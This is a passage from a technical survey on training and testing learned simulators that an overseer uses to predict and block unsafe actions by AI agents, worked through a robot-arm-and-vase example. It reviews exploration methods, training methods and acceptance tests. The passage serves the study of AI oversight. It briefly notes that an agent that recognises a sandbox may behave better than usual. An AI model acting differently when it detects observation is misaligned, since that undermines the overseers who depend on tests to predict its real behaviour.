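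1. For each state and each step of the episode, the collector sets a temporary reward of 1 for being in that state at that step, and 0 otherwise. A standard algorithm learns policies that earn this reward.
2. The collector changes these policies so that they act at random once they reach their state, and puts them all into one pool.
3. The collector repeatedly draws a policy from the pool and records an episode.
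4. The simulator's transition probabilities are simply the frequencies in these recordings.

With enough episodes, there is a high probability that the predicted return is within ε of the real return for every policy and every reward at once. This is almost exactly what an overseer wants. If the reward is 1 at the moment the vase falls and 0 otherwise, the return is the chance of a fall, and the guarantee covers even agents that nobody has built yet.

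The method ignores states that no policy can reach with more than a tiny probability, because they hardly affect any return. For the remaining states, every policy's coefficient is at most 2SAH. This is a worst-case limit, and the coverability of a particular set of agents may be much lower.

The cost is very high. Jin and colleagues prove that in the hardest environments, any method with this guarantee needs a number of episodes proportional to at least

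$$\frac{S^2AH^2}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

With 100 states, 10 actions, 50 steps and an accuracy of one percentage point, this comes to 2.5 trillion episodes, ignoring a constant factor. Learning a good policy for one reward known in advance takes about 1/S as many. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes later algorithms for which the number of episodes grows more slowly with the number of steps, but still with the square of S. It also cites a method for a fixed list of N rewards that needs fewer episodes, with the number growing only with S and the logarithm of N. An overseer with a short list of accidents could use that method to search for the policies most likely to cause each one, but it doesn't guarantee accurate predictions for every other policy.

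Steier contrasts coverage that a collector builds in advance with coverage inherited from an existing dataset. Building it in advance makes most sense when many later tasks will use it. In practice, this means collecting in small or coarse environments, especially software that can run millions of episodes. For the vase task, the most useful idea is probably to train a separate policy to reach each important region.

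### Choosing where to record

The same arm can behave safely with a heavy vase in the corner and dangerously with a light one in the middle. Rigter, Jiang and Posner (2023), in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models*, treat such settings as something the collector can choose. Their method, WAKER, estimates the simulator's error in each environment from the disagreement of an ensemble. It picks the next environment θ at random 20% of the time, and otherwise with probability proportional to

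$$e^{\hat e_\theta/\eta},$$

where ê is the estimated error on a normalised scale and η controls how strongly the method prefers high errors. If three vase positions have estimated errors of 0, 1 and 2 and η is 1, they receive about 14%, 26% and 60% of the recordings.

The researchers compared this with choosing environments uniformly and with using only the hardest one. They trained policies inside each simulator and tested them in 100 random environments. The table gives the average score in the worst ten.

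| Task | WAKER | Uniform choice | Hardest only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Sorting blocks with a car | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| Walking on rough ground | 818 | 749 | 543 |
| Hopping on rough ground | 342 | 279 | 223 |

The simulator's image predictions also had lower errors on the worst 10% of trajectories than when the collector chose environments uniformly, which is more direct evidence for an overseer. The hardest environment alone was a poor source of data because a simulator has to be accurate in the easy environments too. But choosing environments well didn't make up for poor exploration. When the collector took random actions, sorting scores in the first task stayed close to zero however it chose the environments.

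WAKER is worth using when the setting is easy to change. An overseer could use the same rule to choose which of several agents to record next, although Rigter and colleagues didn't test that.

### Comparing exploration with random play

Policy scores don't show whether exploration helps a simulator predict an outside agent. Savov, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration-Driven Generative Interactive Environments*, tested this with old video games. They trained a simulator on random play in many platform games, then fine-tuned it on 10,000 sessions of a single game, collected either through random play or by their AutoExplore agent. The test recordings came from a separate agent trained on each game's own rewards.

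The simulator divides each image into a grid of patches and, for each patch, assigns a probability to each of 1,024 possible codes. AutoExplore's reward is the average entropy of the most uncertain quarter of the patches. The other patches are mostly background that never changes. The reward relies on a single model, so it can't separate what the model hasn't learned from random noise, and it could keep rewarding the agent indefinitely for watching a patch that flickers at random.

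The table shows image quality (PSNR) and how much it drops when the simulator receives a random action instead of the true one. Both are in decibels, and higher is better.

| Game | Quality, random data | Quality, AutoExplore data | Effect of action, random data | Effect of action, AutoExplore data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adventure Island II | 27.8 | 33.6 | 1.24 | 2.09 |
| Super Mario Bros | 34.9 | 37.8 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
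| Smurfs | 22.2 | 29.5 | 0.69 | 2.06 |

The squared error with AutoExplore data was about half of that with random data in Super Mario Bros, and less than a fifth in Smurfs. This is probably because AutoExplore learned to move forward and get past obstacles, while random play seldom gets far from the start. Savov and colleagues also adapted the part of the simulator that draws the images to the newly explored scenes, which may explain some of the improvement in image quality. The test agents played to win, so the experiment doesn't show whether AutoExplore data would help predict a careless player.

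### Recording actions that make a difference

The most recent work looks for actions whose effects are missing from the data. In *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization*, Bateman, Yin and colleagues (2026) start from the problem Nam and colleagues described, in which a simulator trained on expert behaviour learns to ignore the action. They prove that the information that actions carry about the next state sets an upper limit on how much a simulator can gain from knowing the action. If an agent always takes the same action in a given state, that limit is zero, however large the simulator is.

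Their method, AIM, rewards an exploring policy with

$$r=\log\frac{q(a\mid s,s')}{\beta(a\mid s)}+\log\frac{\rho(s)}{d(s)}.$$

Here β is how often the recordings contain action a in state s, and q is the probability of that action once the next state s′ is known. Suppose that near the vase, the recorded arm moves left 95% of the time and right 5% of the time, and that the next state always shows which way it moved. The first term is then 0.05 for moving left and 3.0 for moving right. If an action has no distinguishable effect, the first term is zero, however rare the action is. The second term is larger for states that are important (high ρ) but rare in the recordings (low d).

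Bateman and colleagues tested the method on a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block to a target. The scores below measure how much of the pusher and the block the simulator placed correctly, taking the worse of the two at each step. Higher scores are better, and the margins of error are between 0.01 and 0.03. One test agent was a weak imitator of the expert, one pushed the block away from the target, and one switched between these behaviours.

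| Training episodes | Weak imitator | Switches between both | Pushes block away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 expert | 0.203 | 0.378 | 0.147 |
| 300,000 expert | 0.224 | 0.432 | 0.198 |
| 3,000 expert + 500 AIM | 0.344 | 0.411 | 0.165 |
| 3,000 expert + 500 recovery | 0.215 | 0.406 | 0.169 |
| 3,000 expert + 500 curiosity | 0.186 | 0.383 | 0.158 |
| 3,000 recovery | 0.266 | 0.466 | 0.226 |

For the weak imitator, 500 AIM episodes helped far more than 297,000 extra expert episodes. For the agent that pushed the block away, however, AIM did no better than the same number of episodes of recovering from mistakes. The last row may be the most useful for an overseer. For all three agents, a simulator trained only on 3,000 recovery episodes scored at least as well as one trained on 300,000 expert episodes.

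The curiosity data came from an agent rewarded for prediction error, so this wasn't a test of Plan2Explore. Bateman and colleagues suggest that such exploration can create "islands" of data far from the expert's behaviour, with no data in between. AIM starts with variations on recorded behaviour and spreads outwards, so it is a sensible choice for agents that behave much like known ones. Agents that behave very differently seem to need exploration that favours rare states more strongly. Using only the second term of the reward raised the score from 0.165 to 0.192 for the agent that pushed the block away.

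Fitting the reward once and collecting all 500 episodes with it worked at least as well as refitting it after every 100 episodes. Nobody has tested this on real robots. If it holds there, a person could inspect the exploring policy before it runs, knowing that its reward won't change during collection.

An overseer with a large archive of recordings may not need new ones. *ConfAL-WM* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds to a robot simulator a small network that predicts which parts of the simulator's images will be wrong. It uses these error estimates to give difficult tasks a larger share of a training set limited to 40% of the available recordings, and reports better predictions than with several other ways of scoring the data. This method requires only computing time, but it can't find behaviour that the archive doesn't contain.

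### Behaviour too dangerous to record

An overseer may most need to predict the behaviour that nobody should record. Exploration makes this conflict worse. If a broken vase is one of the states, the first step of reward-free exploration trains policies to break the vase. An agent rewarded for disagreement seeks out crashes while they are rare in its data. *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (2022) argues that exploring safely needs hardly any extra data. But if an explorer never does anything unsafe, its data contains no examples of unsafe behaviour.

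In a restricted workspace, the real robot acts with limits on its speed, force or reach, or with cheap substitutes for valuable objects. The contacts are real, but the restriction removes the most violent ones. At a quarter of its top speed, the arm has a sixteenth of the kinetic energy it has at full speed, so a vase that wobbles in the restricted workspace may fly off the shelf outside it. A plastic copy with the same shape and weight can show whether the vase falls, which is all that the specification covers, but not whether it breaks.

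For software agents, the equivalent is a sandbox, a copy of a computer system with no connection to the real one. An agent can delete every file in it, and the collector can restore the copy a minute later. The sandbox leaves out responses from outside the system, such as a colleague answering a misleading email or a bank reversing a payment. An agent that recognises the sandbox may also behave better than usual. This matters less for training a simulator than for testing an agent, because the simulator only has to learn how the system responds, so the collector can have another agent enter the harmful commands.

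Engineers can stage any number of disasters in a conventional physics simulator, but a learned simulator trained on them will reproduce the physics simulator's mistakes. For any state and action, the learned simulator's L1 error is at most its L1 distance from the physics simulator plus the physics simulator's L1 error. Tests on more simulated data measure only the distance between the two simulators. Engineers can check the physics simulator against slow collisions with a real vase, but those collisions can't confirm that it is accurate at high speed.

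Incident records describe real harm that has already happened, so using them endangers nobody. But they are few, they often lack the exact commands that preceded the accident, and they leave out most of the times when the same action did no harm. Suppose that 10% of fast movements past the vase knock it over. After 1,000 such movements, the archive might contain all 100 accidents but only 50 of the 900 harmless passes. A simulator trained on it would learn that fast movements knock over the vase about 67% of the time. The collector can correct this if someone kept a count of all fast movements past the vase.

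Partly trained agents produce natural failures with almost no extra work, but they still need somewhere safe to fail. They also make beginners' mistakes. Data from an agent that drops the globe on its way to the shelf doesn't show what happens when a skilled agent carries it past the vase at top speed, or when an agent knocks the vase over on purpose.

Some behaviour will remain unrecorded after all this. The overseer can draw a boundary around it, record many approaches to the boundary, and count every predicted crossing as a failure. The simulator then only has to predict whether the arm will cross, not what happens afterwards. Ross and Bagnell did something similar when they stopped a training run if their helicopter got too far from hovering. The boundary causes false alarms, because some crossings would be harmless. With the costs assumed earlier, it is worthwhile wherever more than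 about 2% of crossings would break the vase.

### A collection plan for the vase task

The order below puts cheap and safe sources first. The numbers are again only examples.

1. Run every available agent in the current simulator and compare where it goes with the recordings. List the regions where the coverage is poor for each group of agents in the specification.
2. Gather existing data: successful and failed attempts by saved versions of the policy, and any incident records, with a count of the harmless attempts.
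3. Stage fast collisions from every side in a physics simulator. Use them in the first stage of training, and label them so that nobody later mistakes them for real evidence.
4. Put the real arm in an enclosure with a plastic vase of the right shape and weight. Record the careless policies, trained with no penalty for touching the vase, first at low speed and then up to the mechanical limit. Choose the vase's position with WAKER's rule.
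5. Record in rounds of 200 attempts, half from this mixture and half from the newest version of the current policy under supervision. Retrain after each round.
6. If some regions are still poorly covered, fit an exploration reward once, inspect the resulting policy, and run it in the enclosure. For the current policy's successors, use AIM's full reward. For careless agents, give more weight to rare states.
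7. Knock over a few real vases at several speeds to check that the plastic one falls in the same way.
8. Draw a boundary around whatever the arm still can't safely do, and block every movement that the simulator predicts will cross it.

The overseer should decide when to stop collecting data separately for each group of agents. After a round of training, the group makes 203 new attempts in the enclosure as a test, while the simulator checks every movement. If the vase never falls after a movement that the simulator cleared, collection for that group stops. Otherwise, the new attempts go into the training data and the group tries again, up to three times in total. If the simulator fails all three tests, collection stops anyway, and the simulator may block that group's movements but not clear them. A simulator that lets the vase fall in 2% of attempts has a 1.7% chance of passing one test,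 and at most a 5% chance of passing any of the three. Each test takes up to about an hour at the robot speeds above. The overseer also needs to set a limit on false alarms, because a simulator that blocks every movement would otherwise pass.

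## Training methods that need less diversity

A collection plan like the one for the vase task takes many hours of robot time, so a training method that needed fewer kinds of recording would be useful. Several methods reduce a simulator's error on agents that contributed no data, mostly by making better use of the situations already in the recordings, but none can be used to determine the result of an action that nobody recorded.

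### Telling the simulator whose behaviour it is predicting

An ordinary simulator learns one set of rules from recordings of all the actors. With a large enough network and enough data, that would be ideal, because the true dynamics are the same whoever acts. A smaller network has to compromise between different behaviours. *Policy-conditioned Environment Models are More Generalizable* (Chen, Chen et al., 2024) gives the example of a two-legged robot that sometimes runs, bending its legs alternately, and sometimes jumps, bending them together. If the simulator can tell that the robot is jumping, it can predict jumping more accurately because it doesn't have to fit running at the same time.

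Their policy-conditioned model therefore takes a description of the policy as an extra input:

1. An encoder reads the states and actions of a recording up to the previous step and compresses them into 128 numbers, called an embedding.
2. A decoder receives the embedding and the current state, and guesses the agent's action. It can do this well only if the embedding describes how the agent behaves.
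3. The simulator receives the current state, the action and the embedding, and predicts the next state.
4. Training adjusts all three networks together.

If z_t is the embedding, training makes the average of this quantity small:

$$-\log T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t,z_t)\;-\;\lambda\log p(a_t\mid s_t,z_t).$$

The first term penalises bad predictions of the next state, and the second penalises bad guesses of the action. The weight λ was 0.01.

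The method needs no real recordings of a new agent. The agent starts acting inside the simulator, and the encoder updates the embedding from the simulated steps as the rollout gets longer.

The argument for lower error on unseen policies compares two embeddings. Let e(π, z) be the simulator's average error on policy π's steps when it uses embedding z. The adaptation gain is the improvement from using the new policy's own embedding instead of that of a recorded policy μ:

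$$G(\pi,\mu)=e(\pi,z_\mu)-e(\pi,z_\pi).$$

For every recorded policy μ, Chen and colleagues show that

$$e(\pi,z_\pi)\ \le\ e(\mu,z_\mu)+L\,W(\pi,\mu)-G(\pi,\mu).$$

W measures how far apart the two policies' occupancies are, and L limits how quickly the error can change between similar states and actions. If the error on the recorded policy is 0.02, the product LW is 0.05 and the gain is 0.03, the error on the new policy is at most 0.04, compared with 0.07 without the gain.

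This inequality doesn't prove that the gain is positive. Chen and colleagues assume that the gain is zero for a recorded policy, grows as the new policy becomes less like the recorded ones, and eventually shrinks again. They don't expect either kind of simulator to be accurate for policies very unlike all the recorded ones. In measurements on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the gain followed the assumed pattern.

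### How much the embedding helped

Chen and colleagues tested the method on DOPE, a benchmark for estimating the returns of new policies from existing recordings. Across 11 datasets, the embedding reduced the average error in the predicted return from 0.47 to 0.27, with returns scaled from 0 to 1. It also raised the average rank correlation between predicted and real returns from 0.37 to 0.65. The table shows the errors for four simulated robots.

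| Robot | Medium-replay, ordinary | Medium-replay, conditioned | Medium-expert, ordinary | Medium-expert, conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| Hopper | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| Walker2d | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.17 |
| Ant | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.49 |

For Ant, the embedding made almost no difference, and the rank correlation stayed close to zero.

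Another test used each simulator to pick the best of 20 versions of a policy, all from the end of the policy's training. On a scale where the average version scores 0% and the best scores 100%, the conditioned simulator's choices averaged 57%. The ordinary simulator's choices averaged 6%, little better than choosing at random.

Part of the improvement may come from using a larger network. In Chen and colleagues' results, enlarging the ordinary simulator cut its error from 0.51 to 0.26, and the conditioned simulator reached 0.19, yet they write that a larger ordinary simulator brings no significant improvement. By that measure, size alone accounts for almost four-fifths of the improvement, though less than half of the improvement in ranking. The description of the policy also seems to matter. When the researchers dropped the action-guessing term from training, the conditioned simulator's error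 on three robots rose from 0.21 to 0.36.

Chen and colleagues tested how the diversity of the data affects the simulators. They recorded everything a HalfCheetah policy did in training until it reached a set level of performance, and used a higher level for each more varied dataset. They then tested the simulators on 11 policies that had contributed no data. Both the conditioned and unconditioned simulators improved as the data became more varied, and the conditioned one improved more. The method therefore still depends on diverse data. If all the recordings came from one policy, the encoder would have no other policies to compare it with, and the simulator couldn't learn what a different embedding means.

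The results in the table are less clear. The embedding helped HalfCheetah more with medium-replay data, which come from a policy's whole training history, but it helped Hopper and Walker2d more with medium-expert data, which come from just two policies. Some of these errors have margins of 0.2 or more, so the differences may be noise.

### What the overseer needs to know about the new agent

The overseer must be able to run the agent in the simulator to form an embedding. This doesn't require the agent's weights, training history or action probabilities, so a developer could give the overseer access without handing over the agent.

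The embedding contains no information at the first step and little for some time after that. An overseer checking a single action can use the agent's real history instead, but that history can mislead the simulator. Suppose an arm moves carefully for 40 steps and then swings at the vase. The embedding still describes a careful agent, and if the simulator has learned that vases stay upright around careful agents, it may wrongly predict that this one will too.

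The overseer can check for this mistake by keeping the state and action the same and swapping in a reckless agent's embedding. If the simulator's input includes the complete state, the predicted result shouldn't change, because the real result of an action doesn't depend on who takes it. If the vase now falls in the prediction, at least one of the two predictions is wrong. The check is less conclusive with camera images, because the history may contain useful information that the latest image lacks, such as how heavy the globe is.

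Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) extended the method to video in *WHALE*. During training, one encoder reads the whole recording, while another learns to produce a similar embedding from only the history so far. The team trained a 414-million-parameter version on 970,000 robot demonstrations. They warn that such recordings usually come from experts or near-experts.

Liu and colleagues' 2026 simulator for language agents needs much more access to the agent. It adjusts each predicted reply using gradients of the agent's action probabilities, and it needs an adapter fitted to each new agent. An overseer who can only send messages to the agent through a developer's service can't obtain the gradients or fit the adapter.

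This adjustment also favours replies that lead to situations where the agent's likely next actions resemble the recorded ones. Removing it in a WebShop test made the ranking of agents less accurate, lowering the rank correlation from 0.90 to 0.30. However, a real environment's replies don't depend on what the agent will do next. A simulator with this adjustment could therefore make unusual situations look too rare, including the ones the agent handles badly. Liu and colleagues say their experiments don't cover agents whose behaviour lies entirely outside the data.

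### Giving more weight to similar policies

A developer who cares about one particular policy can give more weight to recordings of similar policies. *Live in the Moment* (Wang, Wongkamjan and colleagues, 2023) addressed the problem that a simulator trained equally on all of an agent's past versions was less accurate for the current version than for the past ones. Training for longer didn't solve this.

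Their method measures how much each past policy's action probabilities differ from the current policy's, averaged over all the recorded states. If this distance is ξ_i for past policy i, the policy's weight is

$$w_i=\frac{1/\xi_i}{\sum_j 1/\xi_j}.$$

Three past policies at distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 would get weights of 57%, 29% and 14%. The current policy's recordings get at least as much weight as those of any past policy, and the method then rescales all the weights to add up to 100%.

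The reweighted simulator had a much smaller one-step error on the current policy for three simulated robots. The policies trained with it also did better. On a simulated humanoid, the average return rose from 4,148 to 5,885. Giving more weight to newer recordings, without measuring similarity, raised it to at most 5,198.

For a single agent, the method adds little storage or training time. Wang and colleagues report that each past policy takes at most a megabyte to store, and that the humanoid's training time rose from 70.8 to 72 hours. But the method needs the action probabilities of every past policy. Nobody has these for a person steering a robot, and other developers may not share theirs.

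Covering many agents at once is harder because their shares of the training data have to add up to 1. Equal data from 20 saved versions of a policy guarantee a concentrability coefficient of at most 20 for each version. If the newest version's share rises from 5% to 40% and the oldest version's falls to 1%, the guarantee improves to 2.5 for the newest but worsens to 100 for the oldest. The overseer could train a separate simulator for each agent, but 50 agents would need 50 simulators. A single simulator for careful and reckless agents needs a compromise mix of data, such as the one calculated for the three target agents in the vase task.

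Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator may generalise less well because it concentrates on the current policy. A developer training one policy can reasonably accept this limitation, but an overseer would face it whenever a different agent arrived.

### Matching the whole distribution of transitions

When a simulator learns one step at a time, the error in the return can grow with the square of the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). One factor comes from the simulated rollout drifting away from the real one, and the other from adding up the rewards.

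Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, analysed a way to avoid the first of these factors. The data-collecting policy acts inside the simulator for whole rollouts. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell simulated triples of state, action and next state from real ones, while the simulator learns to produce triples that the discriminator can't distinguish from real ones. The discriminator can detect when a rollout drifts into states that the real policy never visits, whereas one-step training never tests for this drift.

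Let rewards lie between −R and R. Let ε_π be the largest difference, in any state, between the target policy's action probabilities and those of the data-collecting policy, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For step-by-step fitting with an average one-step KL divergence of ε₁, the error in the return is at most

$$\frac{\sqrt2\,R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\varepsilon_1}+\frac{2\sqrt2\,R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\varepsilon_\pi}.$$

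For distribution matching, let ε₂ be the difference between the real and simulated distributions of triples, measured by the related Jensen–Shannon divergence. The bound becomes

$$\frac{2\sqrt2\,R}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\varepsilon_2}+\frac{2\sqrt2\,R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\varepsilon_\pi}.$$

If γ = 0.99, R = 1, and ε₁ and ε₂ are both one in a million, the first term is about 14 for step-by-step fitting and 0.28 for distribution matching. This comparison overstates the advantage of distribution matching, because matching a whole distribution of rollouts that closely is probably harder than matching single steps.

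Only the first term becomes linear. The second depends on ε_π, which measures how far the target policy differs from the data-collecting one, and it still grows with the square of the effective horizon. Xu and colleagues regard this as unavoidable. If the data-collecting policy goes left 50% of the time in some state and the target policy does so 50.7% of the time, the second term is about 280. The real and predicted returns can't differ by more than 200, so the guarantee is useless. If the target policy takes an action that the data-collecting policy never takes, ε_π is infinite.

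In an experiment by Xu and colleagues with 20 recordings for each of three simulated robots, distribution matching estimated returns more accurately than step-by-step fitting. But they evaluated the same policy that had collected the data, so the result isn't evidence about unseen agents.

### Recent successors

Distribution matching trains two networks against each other, and Zhang and colleagues describe such training as hard to scale. The proof in *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still uses a bound that includes the square of the effective horizon.

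Another way to reduce compounding error is to predict a later state directly from an earlier one and the actions in between, so that not every prediction depends on the previous one. *Any-step Dynamics Model Improves Future Predictions for Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach. *ADM-v2* (Lin, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) extends it to simulate complete episodes and reports reliable policy evaluation on the DOPE benchmark. According to Ni and colleagues, these rollouts can be 1,000 steps long, but the method's strong results in training policies also rely on a penalty for uncertain predictions.

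DOPE is a fairly demanding test because its target policies can differ a lot from the recorded ones. *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments* (2025) lists energy-based transition models, a separate 2024 method, as the best on the benchmark at the time. The paper also reports that pre-training made a plain ensemble of networks less accurate on it. Extra data from other sources can therefore reduce accuracy if the model can't use them well.

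### Two simulators that fit the same recordings

These methods make a simulator more accurate where accuracy matters most, or stop its errors from building up. Predicting the result of an untried action is a separate problem. Suppose no arm in the recordings has ever passed within a centimetre of the vase at full speed. Simulators A and B both predict every recording perfectly and disagree only about what such a pass would do. A predicts that the vase would stay upright, and B predicts that it would fall.

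No training method described here can choose between them using the recordings alone:

- Step-by-step fitting gives both simulators the same error, because the fast pass isn't in the data.
- Reweighting changes how much each recording counts, but both simulators have the same error on every recording.
- Distribution matching runs the data-collecting policies, which never make the fast pass, so both simulators produce the same triples.
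- Policy conditioning adds a description of the agent, but no information about what the vase does.

If an agent makes the fast pass on its first step, with a reward of 1 for every step that starts with the vase upright and γ = 0.9, simulator A predicts a return of 10 and simulator B predicts 1. A method that has only these recordings must give the same answer whichever simulator is right. The answer with the smallest worst-case error is 5.5, which is off by 4.5 either way. An overseer who has to allow or block the movement risks a false clearance or a false alarm. Even a million more recordings of slower passes wouldn't remove that risk, but one recording of the fast pass would show which simulator is right.

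Pre-training on data from outside the recordings can help. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) attributes its simulator's plausible videos of unseen action sequences to pre-training on ManiSkill, a collection of simulated robot tasks. If the pre-training data include fast passes near fragile objects, they provide some of the missing coverage. But for unseen action sequences, the paper gives only selected visual examples, with no error rates.

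The other possible source is an assumption about how the world behaves, such as the limit L in Chen and colleagues' bound. Suppose the simulator is perfect for passes at up to 0.5 metres per second, but at 0.51 the real vase falls and the simulator shows it upright. The error jumps from 0 to 1 over a difference of 0.01 metres per second, so L must be at least 100 per metre per second. With L that large, the bound allows the worst possible error for any agent that passes even 0.01 metres per second faster than the recorded ones. A smaller L would give a tighter bound, but it would require assuming that the vase has no such tipping point.

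## Testing the simulator on agents it has not seen

More recordings of slow passes can't show what a fast pass does to the vase, and testing the simulator on slow passes can't show whether it predicts fast ones correctly. The overseer has to test the simulator on agents left out of its training data and compare its predictions with what those agents do.

### The acceptance test in order

1. Before training starts, set aside whole agents from every group in the specification. None of their recordings may enter the training data.
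2. Write down which outcomes count as unsafe, how large an error each use of the simulator can tolerate, and how many runs the test needs.
3. Run each held-out agent in the real world, or in a reference environment that the overseer trusts, such as the enclosure with the plastic vase. Repeat some of these runs to find out how much real results vary by chance.
4. Run the same agents in the simulator from the same starting positions. Then give the simulator the commands recorded in step 3 and have it predict the outcome of each run.
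5. Compare the results separately for each group of agents.
6. Allow only the uses that the results support.

Choosing test steps at random makes the test too easy. If a robot arm records ten steps a second and a random tenth of them go into the test, nearly every test step has a training step a tenth of a second away. Holding out whole episodes fixes this, but the simulator still learns the habits of the agents it will be tested on. *GigaWorld-1* splits its data by episode, so the same policies can appear in both the training and test data. Two versions of a policy saved one epoch apart are nearly the same agent, so the overseer should hold out entire training runs rather than single versions.

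In step 4, the half that uses recorded commands tests individual predictions, each of which is right or wrong. When the agent is in control, its later commands can differ from the real ones, so the other half can compare only totals such as success rates.

A judge also has to decide what happened in each simulated video. In *WorldFailBench*, two AI models judged every run and agreed 90.1% of the time, and an expert settled the rest. As Wang and colleagues argue in their survey *Towards Safe World Models*, the judge and the simulator should be independent of the agent, because shared data can lead to shared failures. For example, if a language agent and its simulator come from the same base model, both may expect the same faulty command to work.

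### Five measures

*How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) observes that even research closely related to decision-making varies in how directly it tests the use of world models for making decisions. Of the five measures here, one-step error is the least direct test for an overseer who wants to clear actions, and the false-clearance rate is the most direct.

One-step error is the average gap between the predicted and the real next state on the held-out agents' steps. It takes little compute and helps to locate faults, but it doesn't show how errors build up over many steps. Image quality over the first several seconds of video can also be misleading. In *GigaWorld-1*, a video model called SVD had slightly better image quality than Cosmos-Predict2.5 over the first 8 seconds, with a PSNR of 14.05 decibels against 13.65. Between 32 and 40 seconds, SVD had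 fallen to 6.88 decibels, while Cosmos-Predict2.5 had fallen only to 12.83.

Rank correlation measures whether the simulator puts agents in the right order. If d is the difference between an agent's real and predicted rank, and there are n agents with no ties, then

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

A value of 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse. Only six orders are possible with three agents, so a simulator that ranks them at random has a one in six chance of a perfect score.

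The signed error in success rate is the predicted rate minus the real one, so a positive value means the simulator is optimistic. The overseer shouldn't average this error over all agents, because errors of +20 points for careless agents and −20 for experts would cancel out.

Failure-type agreement compares how often each kind of failure happens. If f is the share of all runs that end in a given kind of failure, and there are m kinds, the error is

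$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{\text{kinds}}\bigl|f_{\text{real}}-f_{\text{simulated}}\bigr|.$$

The false-clearance rate is

$$\frac{\text{unsafe runs that the simulator cleared}}{\text{all unsafe runs}}.$$

The false-clearance rate is the share of unsafe runs that the simulator clears, which is different from the share of cleared runs that are unsafe. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 runs are unsafe, and the simulator clears 10 of them along with 970 safe ones. The false-clearance rate is then 50%, even though only about 1% of the cleared runs are unsafe.

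| Measure | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| One-step error | Where predictions start to go wrong | Errors that build up over a rollout |
| Rank correlation | Which agent is better | Whether any of the agents is good enough |
| Signed error | Whether the simulator is optimistic or pessimistic | Wrong predictions that cancel out |
| Failure-type agreement | Whether agents fail in the right way | Mistakes about individual runs |
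| False-clearance rate | How many unsafe runs get through | Needless alarms |

### Correct order, wrong clearances

According to *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, the usual way to validate simulators such as WorldGym is to check whether they preserve the real ranking of policies. That isn't enough for an overseer. Suppose the overseer approves any agent that the simulator predicts will break the vase in fewer than 2% of attempts, and tests four agents:

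| Agent | Real breakage | Predicted breakage | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 0.2% | Approved, correctly |
| B | 4% | 0.8% | Approved, wrongly |
| C | 10% | 1.5% | Approved, wrongly |
| D | 30% | 6% | Rejected, correctly |

The rank correlation is 1, and the ordinary correlation, which also reflects the size of the differences, is above 0.99. Yet if agents B and C each make 1,000 attempts, they will break about 140 vases.

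Multiplying every prediction by five would correct both decisions. But the overseer can find that factor only by running agents in the real world, and a different kind of agent may need a different factor. The error can also change direction. The SciWorld simulator for language agents underestimated success at first, then overestimated it after a change of training data.

### WorldGym and the noisy policy

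Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, ran into this problem with an early version of WorldGym. They trained a video simulator on recordings from several kinds of robot and from LIBERO, a conventional robot simulator that served as the reference environment. The LIBERO data included rollouts of a policy called OpenVLA. They then compared success rates for OpenVLA and three versions of it with random noise added to their actions. GPT-4o judged the simulated videos.

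| Policy and tasks | Success in LIBERO | Success in the learned simulator |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, spatial tasks | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| OpenVLA, object tasks | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| OpenVLA, goal tasks | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| OpenVLA, long tasks | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| Noise level 0.1, all tasks | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Noise level 0.2, all tasks | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| Noise level 0.5, all tasks | 0.00 | 0.12 |

The simulator underestimated the familiar policy and overestimated all three noisy ones, but it ranked the noisy ones correctly. Quevedo and colleagues conclude that it preserves relative rankings.

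That conclusion doesn't extend to comparisons between the familiar policy and the noisy ones. Averaged over the four groups of tasks, the familiar policy succeeds 67% of the time, but the simulator predicts 42%. The least noisy version succeeds 9% of the time, but the simulator predicts 50%. An overseer comparing these predictions would pick the policy that nearly always fails. The predicted difference of 8 percentage points is within the margin of error, so the predictions don't show the real difference of 58 points.

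The judge probably isn't the cause, because GPT-4o rarely mistook a failure for a success when it judged real recordings. Image error would not have been a reliable warning, because in the same study three measures of it correlated at only about 0.4 with people's judgements of whether a generated video matched the real one.

*Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) later reran one of WorldGym's tests with three policies on 17 tasks. It calculated correlations across the 17 tasks for each policy, and across all 51 policy-task pairs. The per-policy correlations measure how well the simulator predicts which tasks are hard, but an overseer choosing between agents needs to know how well it distinguishes the agents on the same task.

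### Commands that ought to fail

In *MiraBench*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured something close to the false-clearance rate. They took command sequences that complete a task and altered them so that they should fail, for example by weakening the grip, opening the gripper too early or overshooting the object. They then counted how often each simulator still showed the task succeeding.

Further training on successful recordings made one simulator, the 2-billion-parameter version of DreamDojo, worse at showing failures. Before this training, it completed 14% of tasks when given normal commands and showed a failure for 48.7% of altered commands. Afterwards, it completed 92% of tasks but showed a failure for only 23.1% of altered commands, falsely showing success for the rest. The 14-billion-parameter version showed a failure for 12.8% of altered commands both before and after the training.

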